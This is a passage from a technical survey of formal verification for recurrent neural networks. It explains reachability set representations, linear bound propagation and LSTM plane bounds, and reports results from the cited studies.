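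MILP solvers also round. They accept small violations of their constraints, which can cause errors when the bounds in a ReLU encoding are loose. If a solver treats d = 0.00001 as zero and u is 100,000, then the constraint h ≤ u·d allows h = 1 for a neuron that should be off. This error produces a false alarm, which running the network on the reported input exposes, but a wrong "no violation exists" result gives no input to run. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested two leading verifiers on nine small problems with their separate attack searches turned off. αβ-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU each declared two unsafe networks safe. NeuralSAT, which relies on a MILP solver, answered eight of the nine correctly and crashed on the other.

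Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its intervals always contain the exact value. It made no mistakes but settled only two of the nine problems within five minutes. Even intervals rounded this way may not contain the deployed network's result, because that result depends on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2, which misses the result of a device that adds them last. The car-parts company Continental (2026) has announced a verifier that accounts for different orders.

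A remedy that takes less computation is to leave a margin for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding in five additions with results below 16 shifts the accumulator's output by less than 0.000003, so a proof that the exact output stays at or below 15 guarantees that the rounded output stays below 16. Murray's certifier does this by bounding the total rounding error and requiring the network's highest-scoring answer to lead by that much more. This lowered the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified only from 95.40% to 95.31% on handwritten digits, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on colour photographs. The same method could in principle work for an unrolled ReLU network, but not yet for networks with tanh or LSTM gates, because Murray's theory excludes activation functions that themselves round.

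Verification can also cover the arithmetic that the device performs. Some networks for small processors use only integers, and *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes their operations bit for bit as an MILP. For floating-point networks, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) translated networks and their components into C code and tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on it. On average, a verifier answered 11% of the 912 problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, with 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

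Eighty of those problems involved Hopfield networks, which are simple recurrent networks that repair corrupted patterns. The networks had 4 to 64 neurons and ran for one to four steps. One tool, CBMC, gave 36 correct answers and 24 false alarms on these problems, and the other seven tools together gave two correct answers. Checking recurrent networks exactly as they run is therefore still unreliable, even over four steps.

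## Propagating sets of hidden states

A mixed-integer program describes all T steps at once, whereas reachability analysis takes them one at a time. It starts from the set of hidden states the network can have before a step and computes the set it can have afterwards. For a plain ReLU network, each pass through the loop computes

H_t = ReLU(W_h H_{t−1} ⊕ W_x X_t + b),

where H_{t−1} contains the possible hidden states after step t−1 and X_t contains the allowed inputs at step t. Multiplying a set by a matrix, or applying ReLU to it, means doing so to every point in the set. The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other, so [0, 3] ⊕ [−3, 3] = [−3, 6]. After the last step, the verifier applies the output weights to H_T and checks whether the result overlaps the forbidden outputs.

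The sum is exact only if every allowed input can follow every hidden state. This holds in a local robustness check, where each input may change independently of the others, but not in a closed loop, where the next input depends on the network's earlier outputs. Adding the two sets would then include combinations of hidden states and inputs that never occur.

Any other approximation comes from how the computer stores the sets. With a simple format, each step is fast to compute, but the stored set may include many states the network cannot reach. A more detailed format can represent the set exactly, though the description may grow at every step.

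### Boxes

The simplest format is a box, which has one interval for each coordinate. Updating a box takes about as much work as running the network twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds.

A box cannot record how the coordinates depend on one another. Consider a network with two hidden neurons and no changing input:

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + b), with W = 0.6 · [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and b = (10, −2).

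The state (10, 10) is a fixed point, since W maps it to (0, 12) and adding b gives (10, 10) again. Suppose the network starts within 0.1 of this point in each coordinate. W rotates this square of possible states by 45 degrees and scales it by about 0.85. After one step, the square is a diamond with corners 0.12 from the centre. After two steps, it is an upright square again, with a half-width of 0.072. After 20 steps, the half-width is about 0.0037.

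Intervals give much looser bounds after the first step. If the state is (p, q), the first coordinate of the next state is 0.6(p − q) + 10. When p and q can each be off by w, their difference can be off by 2w, so the new half-width is 1.2w, as it is for the second coordinate. The first step's bound of 0.12 is correct, but the diamond fills only half of the box around it. The next step treats the whole box as reachable, including the corner (10.12, 10.12), which the network cannot reach. The bound after two steps is 0.144, twice the true value. After 20 steps it is 0.1 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 3.83, about a thousand times too wide.

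Both ReLUs stay active throughout these 20 steps, so the error comes entirely from enclosing a rotated set in a box, known as the wrapping effect. By step 26, the box extends below zero before ReLU is applied, so the verifier can no longer prove that both neurons are active.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope avoids this error. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g_1, …, g_m, its generators, and contains every point

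c + ξ_1 g_1 + … + ξ_m g_m, with each ξ_i between −1 and 1.

The starting square has the generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Multiplying them by W gives (0.06, 0.06) and (−0.06, 0.06), which describe the diamond exactly. The half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries in that coordinate. It is 0.12 after one step, 0.072 after two and 0.0037 after 20. To add an input set, the verifier appends that set's generators to the list, so the list grows with the number of steps.

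ReLU is harder to handle if a neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative. ReLU replaces the negative inputs with zero. The resulting set usually lacks the central symmetry that every zonotope has, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger zonotope. For an input z between −3 and 3, a standard choice allows any output between z/2 and z/2 + 1.5. This includes −1.5 at z = −3, although ReLU never produces a negative number.

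### Stars

A star set is a more flexible relative of the zonotope. It has a centre c and basis vectors v_1, …, v_m, and contains every point

c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m, with Cα ≤ d and l ≤ α ≤ u.

The matrix C and the vector d hold a list of linear inequalities that the coefficients α must satisfy. These inequalities allow a star to represent any bounded convex set with flat faces, symmetric or not. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* used stars for feed-forward networks because linear maps are expensive for polyhedra described by their faces. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, extended the method to recurrent networks. The loop needs three operations:

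- For a linear map, multiply the centre and the basis vectors by the matrix. The inequalities stay the same.
- For a Minkowski sum, add the two centres, join the two lists of basis vectors and keep both lists of inequalities.
- To cut the set along a plane, add one inequality on α.

For example, suppose the accumulator h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t) receives an input α_t between −3 and 3 at each step t. At step 1, α_1 can have either sign, so the verifier splits the star into one where α_1 ≥ 0 and h_1 = α_1, and another where α_1 < 0 and h_1 = 0. Adding α_2 makes the neuron unstable in both stars, so there are four stars after step 2 and 32 after step 5. In all 32, h_5 is at most 15, which proves that the output stays below 16.

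Because the coefficients are the inputs, the stars also show which inputs cause a violation. If the limit is 14 instead of 16, only one of the 32 stars reaches it, the one in which every ReLU is active and h_5 = α_1 + … + α_5. Adding the inequality α_1 + … + α_5 ≥ 14 leaves a star containing exactly the violating input sequences. In each of these sequences, every input is at least 2. A mixed-integer solver would have returned only one violating sequence.

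In general, each of the n hidden neurons can double the number of stars at each step, and each of the p output neurons can double it again if the output also passes through ReLU. Tran and colleagues therefore prove a worst case of 2^(Tn+p) stars at step T. The number of inequalities in each star grows only linearly with T. The accumulator, with n = 1 and no ReLU on the output, reaches this worst case even though its reachable set is exactly the single interval [0, 3t].

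Tran and colleagues present the Minkowski sum as a way to avoid unrolling the recurrent network into a large feed-forward one. But the star still gains variables for the new inputs at every step, so its description grows with the horizon, much as an unrolled network does.

### One star instead of many

To avoid splitting, the verifier can enclose both parts of an unstable ReLU in a triangle. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output becomes a new variable y with three constraints:

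y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. For l = −3 and u = 3, its area is 4.5, half that of the zonotope's parallelogram. Each layer now produces a single star with at most n new variables and 3n new inequalities.

For the accumulator, the top corner of the triangle lies on the true graph, so the largest output at step t is still exactly 3t, and one star is enough to prove the limit of 16. The link to the inputs is looser, though. An input of 0 at step 1 gives h_1 = 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 1.5. A violation in the enlarged set may therefore be spurious, so the verifier returns "unknown" when it finds one.

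The triangle needs l and u for every neuron. Solving two linear programs per neuron gives the tightest values the star allows. A faster estimate uses only the lower and upper bounds on α and ignores the other inequalities. Tran and colleagues mix the two with a relaxation factor. At 0%, the verifier solves linear programs for all unstable neurons, and at 100% it uses only estimates. In between, it solves linear programs for the neurons with the largest triangles, where a loose bound does the most harm. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses the same family of methods, notes that the relaxed set contains the unrelaxed approximation, which contains the exact set. All three can therefore prove safety, but only the exact set can establish a violation.

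### The speaker-recognition experiments

Tran and colleagues compared their method with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool from the pendulum experiment, and RnnVerify, the tool that Jacoby and colleagues built to find invariants. Jacoby and colleagues had trained the test networks on speech recordings to identify which of 20 people is speaking, but the test inputs were 25 randomly generated vectors of 40 numbers, each repeated at every step. The three methods checked whether the network's answer after the last step stays the same when every number can change by up to 0.01 at each step.

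On a small network with one recurrent layer, exact stars were about ten times faster than RNSVerify at 20 steps. They took about 25 seconds per input on average, but 13 of the 25 inputs took less than 0.2 seconds each, while two accounted for 87% of the total time. For the slowest input, the number of stars rose from 3 at five steps to 34, 377 and finally 4,181 at 20 steps, or by about 62% per step. Ten other inputs still had only one star at 20 steps. The running time of exact analysis therefore depends heavily on how many neurons are unstable near the chosen input, which cannot be determined from the size of the network.

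The comparison also cast doubt on RnnVerify, which had reported that the small network was robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20. At 20 steps, exact stars found violations for 12 of those inputs. If both tools checked the same property, at least one was wrong. Tran and colleagues then raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1, and RnnVerify still reported that every input was robust. This suggests that the error lies in RnnVerify or in how it encoded the property, since so large a change would be expected to alter at least some answers. Running the network on a sequence from one of the violating stars would confirm the violation directly.

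Larger networks required the approximate method. In the table, N(a, b) has recurrent layers of a and b neurons (b = 0 means only one recurrent layer), followed by five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs each. Each entry gives how many of 25 inputs were proved robust at 20 steps and the average time.

| Network | RnnVerify | Star, no relaxation | Star, full relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 0) | 25 in 4.98 s | 23 in 0.08 s | 23 in 0.05 s |
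| N(2, 2) | 25 in 8.31 s | 9 in 91.68 s | 6 in 0.28 s |
| N(4, 0) | 12 in 150.75 s | 25 in 0.13 s | 24 in 0.05 s |
| N(4, 2) | 15 in 14.07 s | 18 in 14.28 s | 15 in 0.33 s |
| N(4, 4) | 8 in 2.61 s | 21 in 509.02 s | 12 in 0.43 s |
| N(8, 0) | 2 in 14.37 s | 17 in 10.60 s | 9 in 0.07 s |

Across all six networks and horizons from 2 to 20, the unrelaxed star proved 2,463 of 2,850 cases, RnnVerify 2,191 and the fully relaxed star 1,978. Given the doubts about RnnVerify, some of the cases it "proved" may not be robust, so its higher counts on the two smallest networks are weak evidence that it is more precise there.

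The second recurrent layer made a large difference to the running time. On N(4, 4), the unrelaxed star took 0.07 seconds at five steps and 509 seconds at 20. By then the star has 800 variables for the inputs alone, plus one for each unstable neuron, and the verifier must solve linear programs over all of them. Relaxing halfway did not always save time. At 15 steps on the same network, it took 114 seconds instead of 70 and proved 17 cases instead of 25. The looser bounds probably made more neurons look unstable, which added variables to every later program. Full relaxation avoids the linear programs, and its average time never exceeded half a second.

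These exact methods rely on ReLU being made of two straight pieces. For the curved activations in LSTMs and GRUs, stars give only over-approximations. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applied stars to LSTMs that classify sounds, and *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) added a lower-memory version for LSTMs and GRUs. Its recurrent experiments covered only two time steps.

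### Polytopes and stars over 110 steps

A polytope is a bounded convex set with flat faces. The usual way to represent one is as a list of its corners or a list of its faces, though a star can represent the same set. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) use both lists. They find the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur, cut the polytope into one piece per combination, and apply the matching linear map to the corners of each piece. They then convert the corners back into faces for the next cut.

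Their network imitates people and animals in a neuroscience experiment where the subject watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average. It has only seven hidden neurons but runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the response. The team tried to verify, among other properties, that the network always chooses the correct direction if every input during the movement falls within a given range. They tested 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each, and compared their method with the star sets in *NNV* (2020), a MATLAB toolbox for verifying neural networks.

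Interval arithmetic alone settled 19 ranges, taking 0.2 seconds on average. Boxes can therefore work over long horizons if the network's weights do not enlarge them too much. Exact stars settled only 16 of these 19 within the limit.

The two methods had different weaknesses on the harder ranges. On eight ranges with positive inputs, the number of separate sets grew very quickly. The polytope method solved four of these ranges and exact stars solved none. On three ranges with negative inputs, the polytope method solved none, because its polytopes had about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. Exact stars solved all three in half a second each. A star keeps its inequalities in terms of α, so the verifier never has to compute the faces of the set of hidden states. That advantage disappears when a method must test whether one set contains another, because NNV then has to convert the star into an ordinary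 polytope. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues needed this test for their invariant search, which solved all eight positive ranges.

### Properties that relate several steps

The checks so far test whether the output enters a forbidden region. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows conditions that relate different steps. These are written in an extension of linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". In the extension, x is the vector at the current step and Xx is the vector at the next, so "always Xx ≥ x" describes a sequence that never decreases. One formula describes the allowed inputs and another the required outputs.

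For a fixed length of k steps, they treat a sequence of n-dimensional vectors as one point in nk-dimensional space. They prove that, for any formula, the sequences that satisfy it form a finite union of polyhedra. The operator "until" becomes a list of alternatives, one for each step at which the awaited condition could be met. The verifier computes the set of output sequences and checks whether it lies inside the required set.

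Liang and colleagues chose polyhedra over stars partly because polyhedra can be unbounded. Requiring a sequence to rise sets no upper limit on its values, so no bounded star could contain every rising sequence. ReLU also turns a union of polyhedra into another union of polyhedra, which is not true of zonotopes.

The number of corners can become too large to handle. If a polyhedron has 100 corners on each side of the plane where a neuron's input is zero, the procedure for one ReLU can create up to 10,000 new ones. Even the starting set can have too many. A box that allows small changes to eight numbers at each of six steps has 2⁴⁸ corners, about 280 trillion, although a star describes it with 48 basis vectors. For a test network with this input size, Liang and colleagues allowed changes at only one step at a time.

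To reduce the number of corners, the verifier encloses a polyhedron in a simpler one of the same dimension. Combined with a shortcut that temporarily drops lower-dimensional pieces, this cut the time on the same network from about 14 seconds to 1.1 seconds. All four robustness properties in that comparison still held. If the enlarged set violates a property, the verifier works backwards through the network to check whether any allowed input leads to the violation.

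When a property fails, the tool can also estimate what fraction of the output set satisfies it. For example, it checked whether a network with one input and two hidden neurons assigns every rising sequence of length three to the second class. This property failed, with 17.4% of the output set satisfying it. Another property, that one output falls at every step whenever the second input is not positive, also failed, with 69.4% satisfying it. The checks took 0.04 and 0.15 seconds, respectively.

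The fraction of the output set above a threshold can differ from the fraction of inputs that produce outputs above it. After one step, the accumulator's outputs fill [0, 3], and two thirds of that interval lies above 1. But only a third of the inputs in [−3, 3] produce an output above 1, because half of them produce 0. The percentages therefore do not measure how often a network fails on randomly chosen inputs. All five test networks had random weights and read at most six steps, so the experiments show that the logic works but provide little evidence about trained networks of useful size.

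### Hybrid zonotopes

Exact stars and polytopes both store a separate set for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. A hybrid zonotope stores all the combinations together. It contains every point

c + G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b, with A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = d.

Each entry of ξ_c can be any number from −1 to 1, each entry of ξ_b must be −1 or 1, and the equations link the two. For example, 5ξ_b + ξ_c describes two separate intervals, [−6, −4] and [4, 6]. With k binary entries, one hybrid zonotope can represent the union of up to 2^k convex sets.

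*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses this format for recurrent networks. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations, so the accumulator over five steps needs five binary variables instead of 32 stars. Checking whether the set overlaps a forbidden region is still difficult, because it requires solving a mixed-integer program, which in the worst case means searching through all the combinations.

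The formats compare as follows:

| Format | Linear map | Adding an input set | Unstable ReLU | Finding a coordinate's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | loses links between coordinates | exact | exact for each coordinate alone | immediate |
| Zonotope | exact | exact, more generators | enclosed in a parallelogram | a sum of absolute values |
| Polytopes stored as corners | exact | exact, more corners | exact, splits the set | compare all corners |
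| Many stars | exact | exact, more variables | exact, splits the star | two linear programs per star |
| One star | exact | exact, more variables | enclosed in a triangle | two linear programs |
| Hybrid zonotope | exact | exact, more variables | exact, one more binary variable | two mixed-integer programs |

### Closed loops, forwards and backwards

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early reachability tools for closed loops, which combine a network with a model of its environment, often produced sets that were far too large.

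Zhang and Xu consider loops in which one recurrent network imitates the controlled system and another imitates the controller. Together they form a single recurrent network whose output becomes its next input. The hidden state and the input at any step both depend on the same starting state, so adding their sets as if they were independent would include combinations that cannot occur. Zhang and Xu avoid this by using the same variables for the starting state in both sets.

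Their method records pairs (x_1, x_t) of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. For example, suppose a loop without hidden memory follows x_{t+1} = ReLU(x_t − 1), with starting states between 0 and 4. The pairs for step 3 are all (x_1, max(0, x_1 − 2)). To find where starting states in [3, 4] lead, the verifier keeps the pairs whose first number is in that range and reads off the second, which gives [1, 2]. To find which starting states lead to a value of at most 0.5, it uses the same pairs, keeps those whose second number is at most 0.5, and reads off the first, which gives the backward reachable set [0, 2.5].

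Either direction can prove safety. The loop is safe for T steps if no forward set overlaps the unsafe region, or if no backward set from the unsafe region overlaps the starting set. Zhang and Xu recommend going forwards for a proof, because the starting set is usually small and leaves few neurons unstable. The backward calculation needs pairs for the whole range of states that might matter. It is more useful after a proof has failed, because it identifies the starting states from which the loop produces an unsafe sequence. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024) had earlier computed over-approximated backward sets for neural networks that control nonlinear systems, in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*.

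To limit computation, the user can cap the number of binary variables. The verifier ranks the unstable ReLUs from all layers and steps by the area of their triangles, −lu/2, then treats those with the largest areas exactly and encloses the rest in triangles. Raising the cap never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once every unstable ReLU has a binary variable. Tran and colleagues also rank neurons by triangle area, but only within one layer at a time, and their relaxed method still encloses every unstable ReLU in a triangle.

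Zhang and Xu tested two systems, both over five time points. The first was a double integrator, an object whose acceleration the controller sets. They modeled the whole loop with a single recurrent layer of ten neurons, and the reachable set shrank as they allowed more binary variables. The second was a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. Four neurons imitated the carts, and eight imitated a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and replans at every step. The time points were 0.1 seconds apart, so the analysis covered 0.4 seconds of motion.

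The number of unstable ReLUs in the cart system rose from three at the second time point to nine at the fifth. Using nine binary variables gave the exact set, while using two gave a visibly larger set that contained it. Zhang and Xu also chose a small unsafe region and calculated which starting positions and velocities lead into it at the fifth time point. As in the pendulum experiment, the results are exact for the trained networks but not for the original system.

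Zhang and Xu report no running times and list efficiency as future work. Nine unstable ReLUs allow at most 512 combinations, few enough to check one by one, so the tests don't show how the method would perform on a problem where the compact format matters.

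## Linear bounds, gated cells and refinement

A star describes the possible hidden states closely, but finding the range of a single neuron can require solving linear programs over all the star's variables. Linear bound propagation avoids these programs. For each neuron, it stores two linear functions that bound the neuron's output from below and above. To bound the network's output, the verifier substitutes these functions backwards, one step at a time, until only the inputs are left. Tools such as CROWN and DeepPoly work this way on feed-forward networks. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

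### Bounding two steps

The input to the activation function is z_t = W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b, so h_t = σ(z_t). After two steps, the score of one class is s = w · h_2 + c, where w is a row of W_y and c is the matching entry of b_y. The goal is to find an upper bound on s that holds for all allowed inputs.

Suppose the verifier already has a range [l, u] for each coordinate of z_1 and z_2. Within that range, it encloses the activation function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose range crosses zero, the lines are

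αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that encloses a ReLU in a star. Lin and Hong use the same slope, u/(u − l), for the lower line. If the range does not cross zero, both lines coincide with the ReLU, so the bound is exact.

The substitution then goes as follows:

1. Replace each coordinate of h_2 by one of its lines. Where the weight in w is positive, use the upper line. Where it is negative, use the lower line, because a smaller value then gives a larger score. The result has the form s ≤ v_2 · z_2 + constant.
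2. Write out z_2, which gives s ≤ (v_2 W_h) · h_1 + (v_2 W_x) · x_2 + constant.
3. Treat v_2 W_h as the new weights on h_1 and repeat both operations. Since h_0 is fixed, only the inputs remain: s ≤ a_1 · x_1 + a_2 · x_2 + k, where a_t = v_t W_x.

The last task is to maximise this expression when each x_t may lie anywhere within distance r of a given input x̄_t. The answer depends on how one measures distance. If every coordinate may change by up to r, a_t · x_t can grow by r times the sum of the absolute values in a_t. If r limits the straight-line distance, the growth is r times the length of a_t, and if r limits the total change over all coordinates, it is r times the largest absolute value in a_t. For a_t = (3, −4) and r = 0.1, these increases are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. In general, when the p-norm measures the change, the dual norm ‖a_t‖_q gives the growth, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The final bound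 is

s ≤ k + a_1 · x̄_1 + a_2 · x̄_2 + r(‖a_1‖_q + ‖a_2‖_q).

A lower bound follows from the same steps with the two lines exchanged.

For the accumulator with inputs in [−3, 3], z_1 = x_1 lies in [−3, 3], so h_1 ≤ x_1/2 + 3/2. Then z_2 = h_1 + x_2 lies in [−3, 6], so h_2 ≤ ⅔(h_1 + x_2) + 2. Substituting the first bound into the second gives

h_2 ≤ x_1/3 + 2x_2/3 + 3,

which is largest at x_1 = x_2 = 3, where it equals 6, the true maximum. The lower bound depends on the choice of α. A flat line (α = 0) gives h_1 ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1/2 gives only h_1 ≥ −1.5. The triangle in a star keeps both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, whereas linear bound propagation has to settle on one lower line.

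The same procedure computes the ranges [l, u], treating each z_t in turn as the output. The range at step t needs t rounds of substitution, so T steps need about T²/2 rounds, or 5,050 for a hundred steps. The number of rounds grows only quadratically because the verifier never splits into cases. The procedure also avoids the error that boxes introduce on the previous section's rotating network, because the linear bounds are exact for that network.

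POPQORN certifies a classification if the lower bound on the correct class's score is at least the upper bound on every other score. Later tools bound the difference between two scores directly, which is tighter. For example, if two scores are h and h + 1, with h between 0 and 3, their ranges [0, 3] and [1, 4] overlap even though the second score is always higher by 1. POPQORN finds the largest radius it can certify by binary search, repeating the whole calculation at each step because the lines depend on r.

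Ko and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by cutting each image into slices that the network reads in order. They also attacked the same networks to find small changes to the image that alter the answer. The smallest change that alters the answer lies between the certified radius and the size of the attack. For a plain network with 64 hidden neurons and four slices, the certified radius averaged 0.0219 per pixel and the attack needed 0.2957, about 14 times as much. With 14 slices, the figures were 0.0087 and 0.3267, about 38 times as much. The network with 14 slices was no easier to attack, so its smaller certified radius probably reflects looser bounds.

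### Planes for gated cells

An LSTM computes three products for every coordinate at every step: the forget gate times the old cell state, the input gate times a candidate value, and the output gate times the tanh of the new cell state. Each gate is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The verifier has to bound functions such as sigmoid(v) · tanh(w), which depend on two input-dependent quantities. This requires two planes of the form αv + βw + γ instead of two lines, with one plane below the surface and one above it over the whole rectangle of possible values of v and w. Verifying GRUs requires such planes too.

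The product of two bounded variables can be bounded by simple planes. If x ≥ x_l and y ≥ y_l, then (x − x_l)(y − y_l) ≥ 0, which expands to xy ≥ y_l x + x_l y − x_l y_l. For a gate g between 0 and 1 and a cell state c between −1 and 1, this bound and the matching upper bound give −g ≤ gc ≤ g. At the centre of the rectangle, where g = 1/2 and c = 0, the product is 0 but the planes allow any value from −1/2 to 1/2. The error of each plane at the centre is a quarter of the rectangle's area, so halving both ranges divides it by four.

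The surface sigmoid(v) · tanh(w) bends upwards in some places and downwards in others. According to Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, no closed formula gives its tightest planes. Bounding the sigmoid, the tanh and their product in turn adds three approximation errors instead of one. Speed also matters because an LSTM with 32 units has 672 products over seven steps, and each needs a lower and an upper plane.

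POPQORN searches for each plane by gradient descent, which adjusts its coefficients in small steps. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 images for LSTMs with four slices, and a day for LSTMs with 14.

Du, Ji and colleagues replaced the search with formulas in *Cert-RNN*. The formulas cover nine cases for sigmoid times tanh, depending on the limits of v and w, and three for sigmoid times an ordinary variable. The two planes are always parallel, so the enclosed region fits into a zonotope with one new generator, and the tool carries zonotopes forwards through the network. On their smallest LSTM, with one layer of 32 units, Cert-RNN took 2.66 minutes on average and POPQORN took 46.78, while the average certified radius rose from 0.0152 to 0.0187. On their deepest LSTM, with seven layers, the radius hardly changed (0.0056 against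 0.0054), but the time fell from about 25 hours to 91 minutes. For plain networks, which have no products, Cert-RNN was several times slower than POPQORN but certified larger radii, for example 0.0157 instead of 0.0084 on a network with two layers of 32 units.

Du and colleagues also certified LSTMs that classify film reviews, toxic comments and web addresses. The certified radii were around 0.01, and certification for the web addresses took almost a week. The tests allowed only one word or character to change at a time, and the radius applies to the vector that represents it. A radius that small is unlikely to reach the vector of any other word, so the certificates provide little evidence of robustness to attacks that replace words.

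Ryou and colleagues built a verifier called Prover, which finds a lower plane in three steps:

1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle.
2. It solves a small linear program for the plane that lies on or below the surface at all 100 points with the smallest total gap.
3. Between the points, the plane may still rise above the surface. Prover calculates the largest overshoot exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.

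The third step is possible because the overshoot is largest either at a corner of the rectangle or at a point on an edge or in the interior where a derivative is zero. Prover solves the equations for those points and checks each solution. The shift makes the plane sound whichever random points were drawn, and drawing more points only makes it tighter.

The plane with the smallest gap is not always the best one for the proof as a whole. Prover therefore computes five candidates for each bound, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in the triangles formed by its diagonals. Any weighted average of valid planes is also valid if the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of all the planes together to raise the lower bound on the correct answer's score minus another answer's score. In an example with a single LSTM cell, this raised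 the bound from an inconclusive −0.11 to 0.01, which proves that the answer is robust.

### Prover on speech, images and motion

Ryou and colleagues first compared Prover with POPQORN on ten digit images, using a 32-unit LSTM that reads each image as seven slices and allowing only one slice to change at a time. Changes to the first slice took longest to certify: 2,160 seconds per image with POPQORN, 348 with Prover's weighted planes and 65 with its single planes. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN for every slice. Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN on different networks and computers, so the two sets of results do not show whether Cert-RNN or Prover is more precise.

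All three methods certified smaller radii for early slices than for late ones. Ko and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LSTMs that read pen strokes, and explained that early points influence the shape of a digit more. Ryou and colleagues suggest another reason: an approximation error at the first slice passes through every later step. A small certified radius may therefore mean that an input is important, or only that the verifier's bounds are loose there.

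For the main image test, every pixel could change by up to 0.01. Ryou and colleagues ran Prover on the first 100 images that each network classified correctly:

| Slices | Units per layer | Layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, weighted planes | Time, weighted planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
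| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Going from four slices to seven lowered the share of images certified from 89% to 56% with single planes and from 91% to 63% with weighted ones. Quadrupling the units to 128 caused no such drop, and both versions certified 95%. Adding layers lowered the share for single planes but not for weighted ones, perhaps because a deeper network gives gradient descent more weights to adjust. The advantage of weighted planes also grows with the radius. With two layers and a radius of 0.013, they certified 89% of the images, compared with 39% for single planes.

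Speech classifiers usually convert the sound wave into the energy in each frequency band before the network runs. This conversion involves squares and logarithms, which Prover also bounds with lines. When Ryou and colleagues used plain intervals for the conversion instead, the share of recordings certified with single planes fell from 86% to 61% for the smallest changes, and from 70% to 20% for changes about three times as large.

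Those recordings were of spoken digits. The classifier had two LSTM layers of 32 units, read 14.7 frames on average and was right 83.6% of the time. Ryou and colleagues measured changes in decibels relative to the loudest sample in the recording. The 86% applies to changes of −90 dB, or about one part in 31,600, and the 70% to −80 dB, or one part in 10,000. At −70 dB, weighted planes certified twice as many recordings as single ones. A second classifier, with two LSTM layers of 50 units, distinguished 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. With weighted planes, Prover certified 75% of the recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

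These changes are extremely small. A 16-bit recording stores each sample as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. At −100 dB, each sample in even the loudest recording may change by at most a third of a unit, less than the format can store. At −70 dB, the limit is about ten units. Prover was the first tool to certify a speech classifier from the sound wave to the answer, but its guarantees cover changes much quieter than most real background noise.

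The largest network in these experiments recognised six physical activities from a phone's motion sensors. It had four LSTM layers of 256 units, read up to six seconds of data in half-second windows, and was 88% accurate. Weighted planes certified more inputs than single planes at every radius tested. The checks took less time than those for speech, even though the network was much larger, because Prover compares the correct class with each of the others separately, and there were only five others.

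### Splitting a range in two

When a bound is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can refine it. Prover does this by choosing better planes. A verifier can also split a neuron's range and verify each part separately. The property holds if the verifier can prove it for every part.

The clipping function from the section on undecidability, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is a small example. If x lies between −2 and 2, the true output is never above 1. With the slope that Lin and Hong use for both lines, the bounds are ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1 and ReLU(x − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/4. The output is then at most x/4 + 5/4, which reaches 1.75 at x = 2. Changing the slope of the lower line from 1/4 to 1/2 reduces this limit to 1.5, the lowest that any slope gives.

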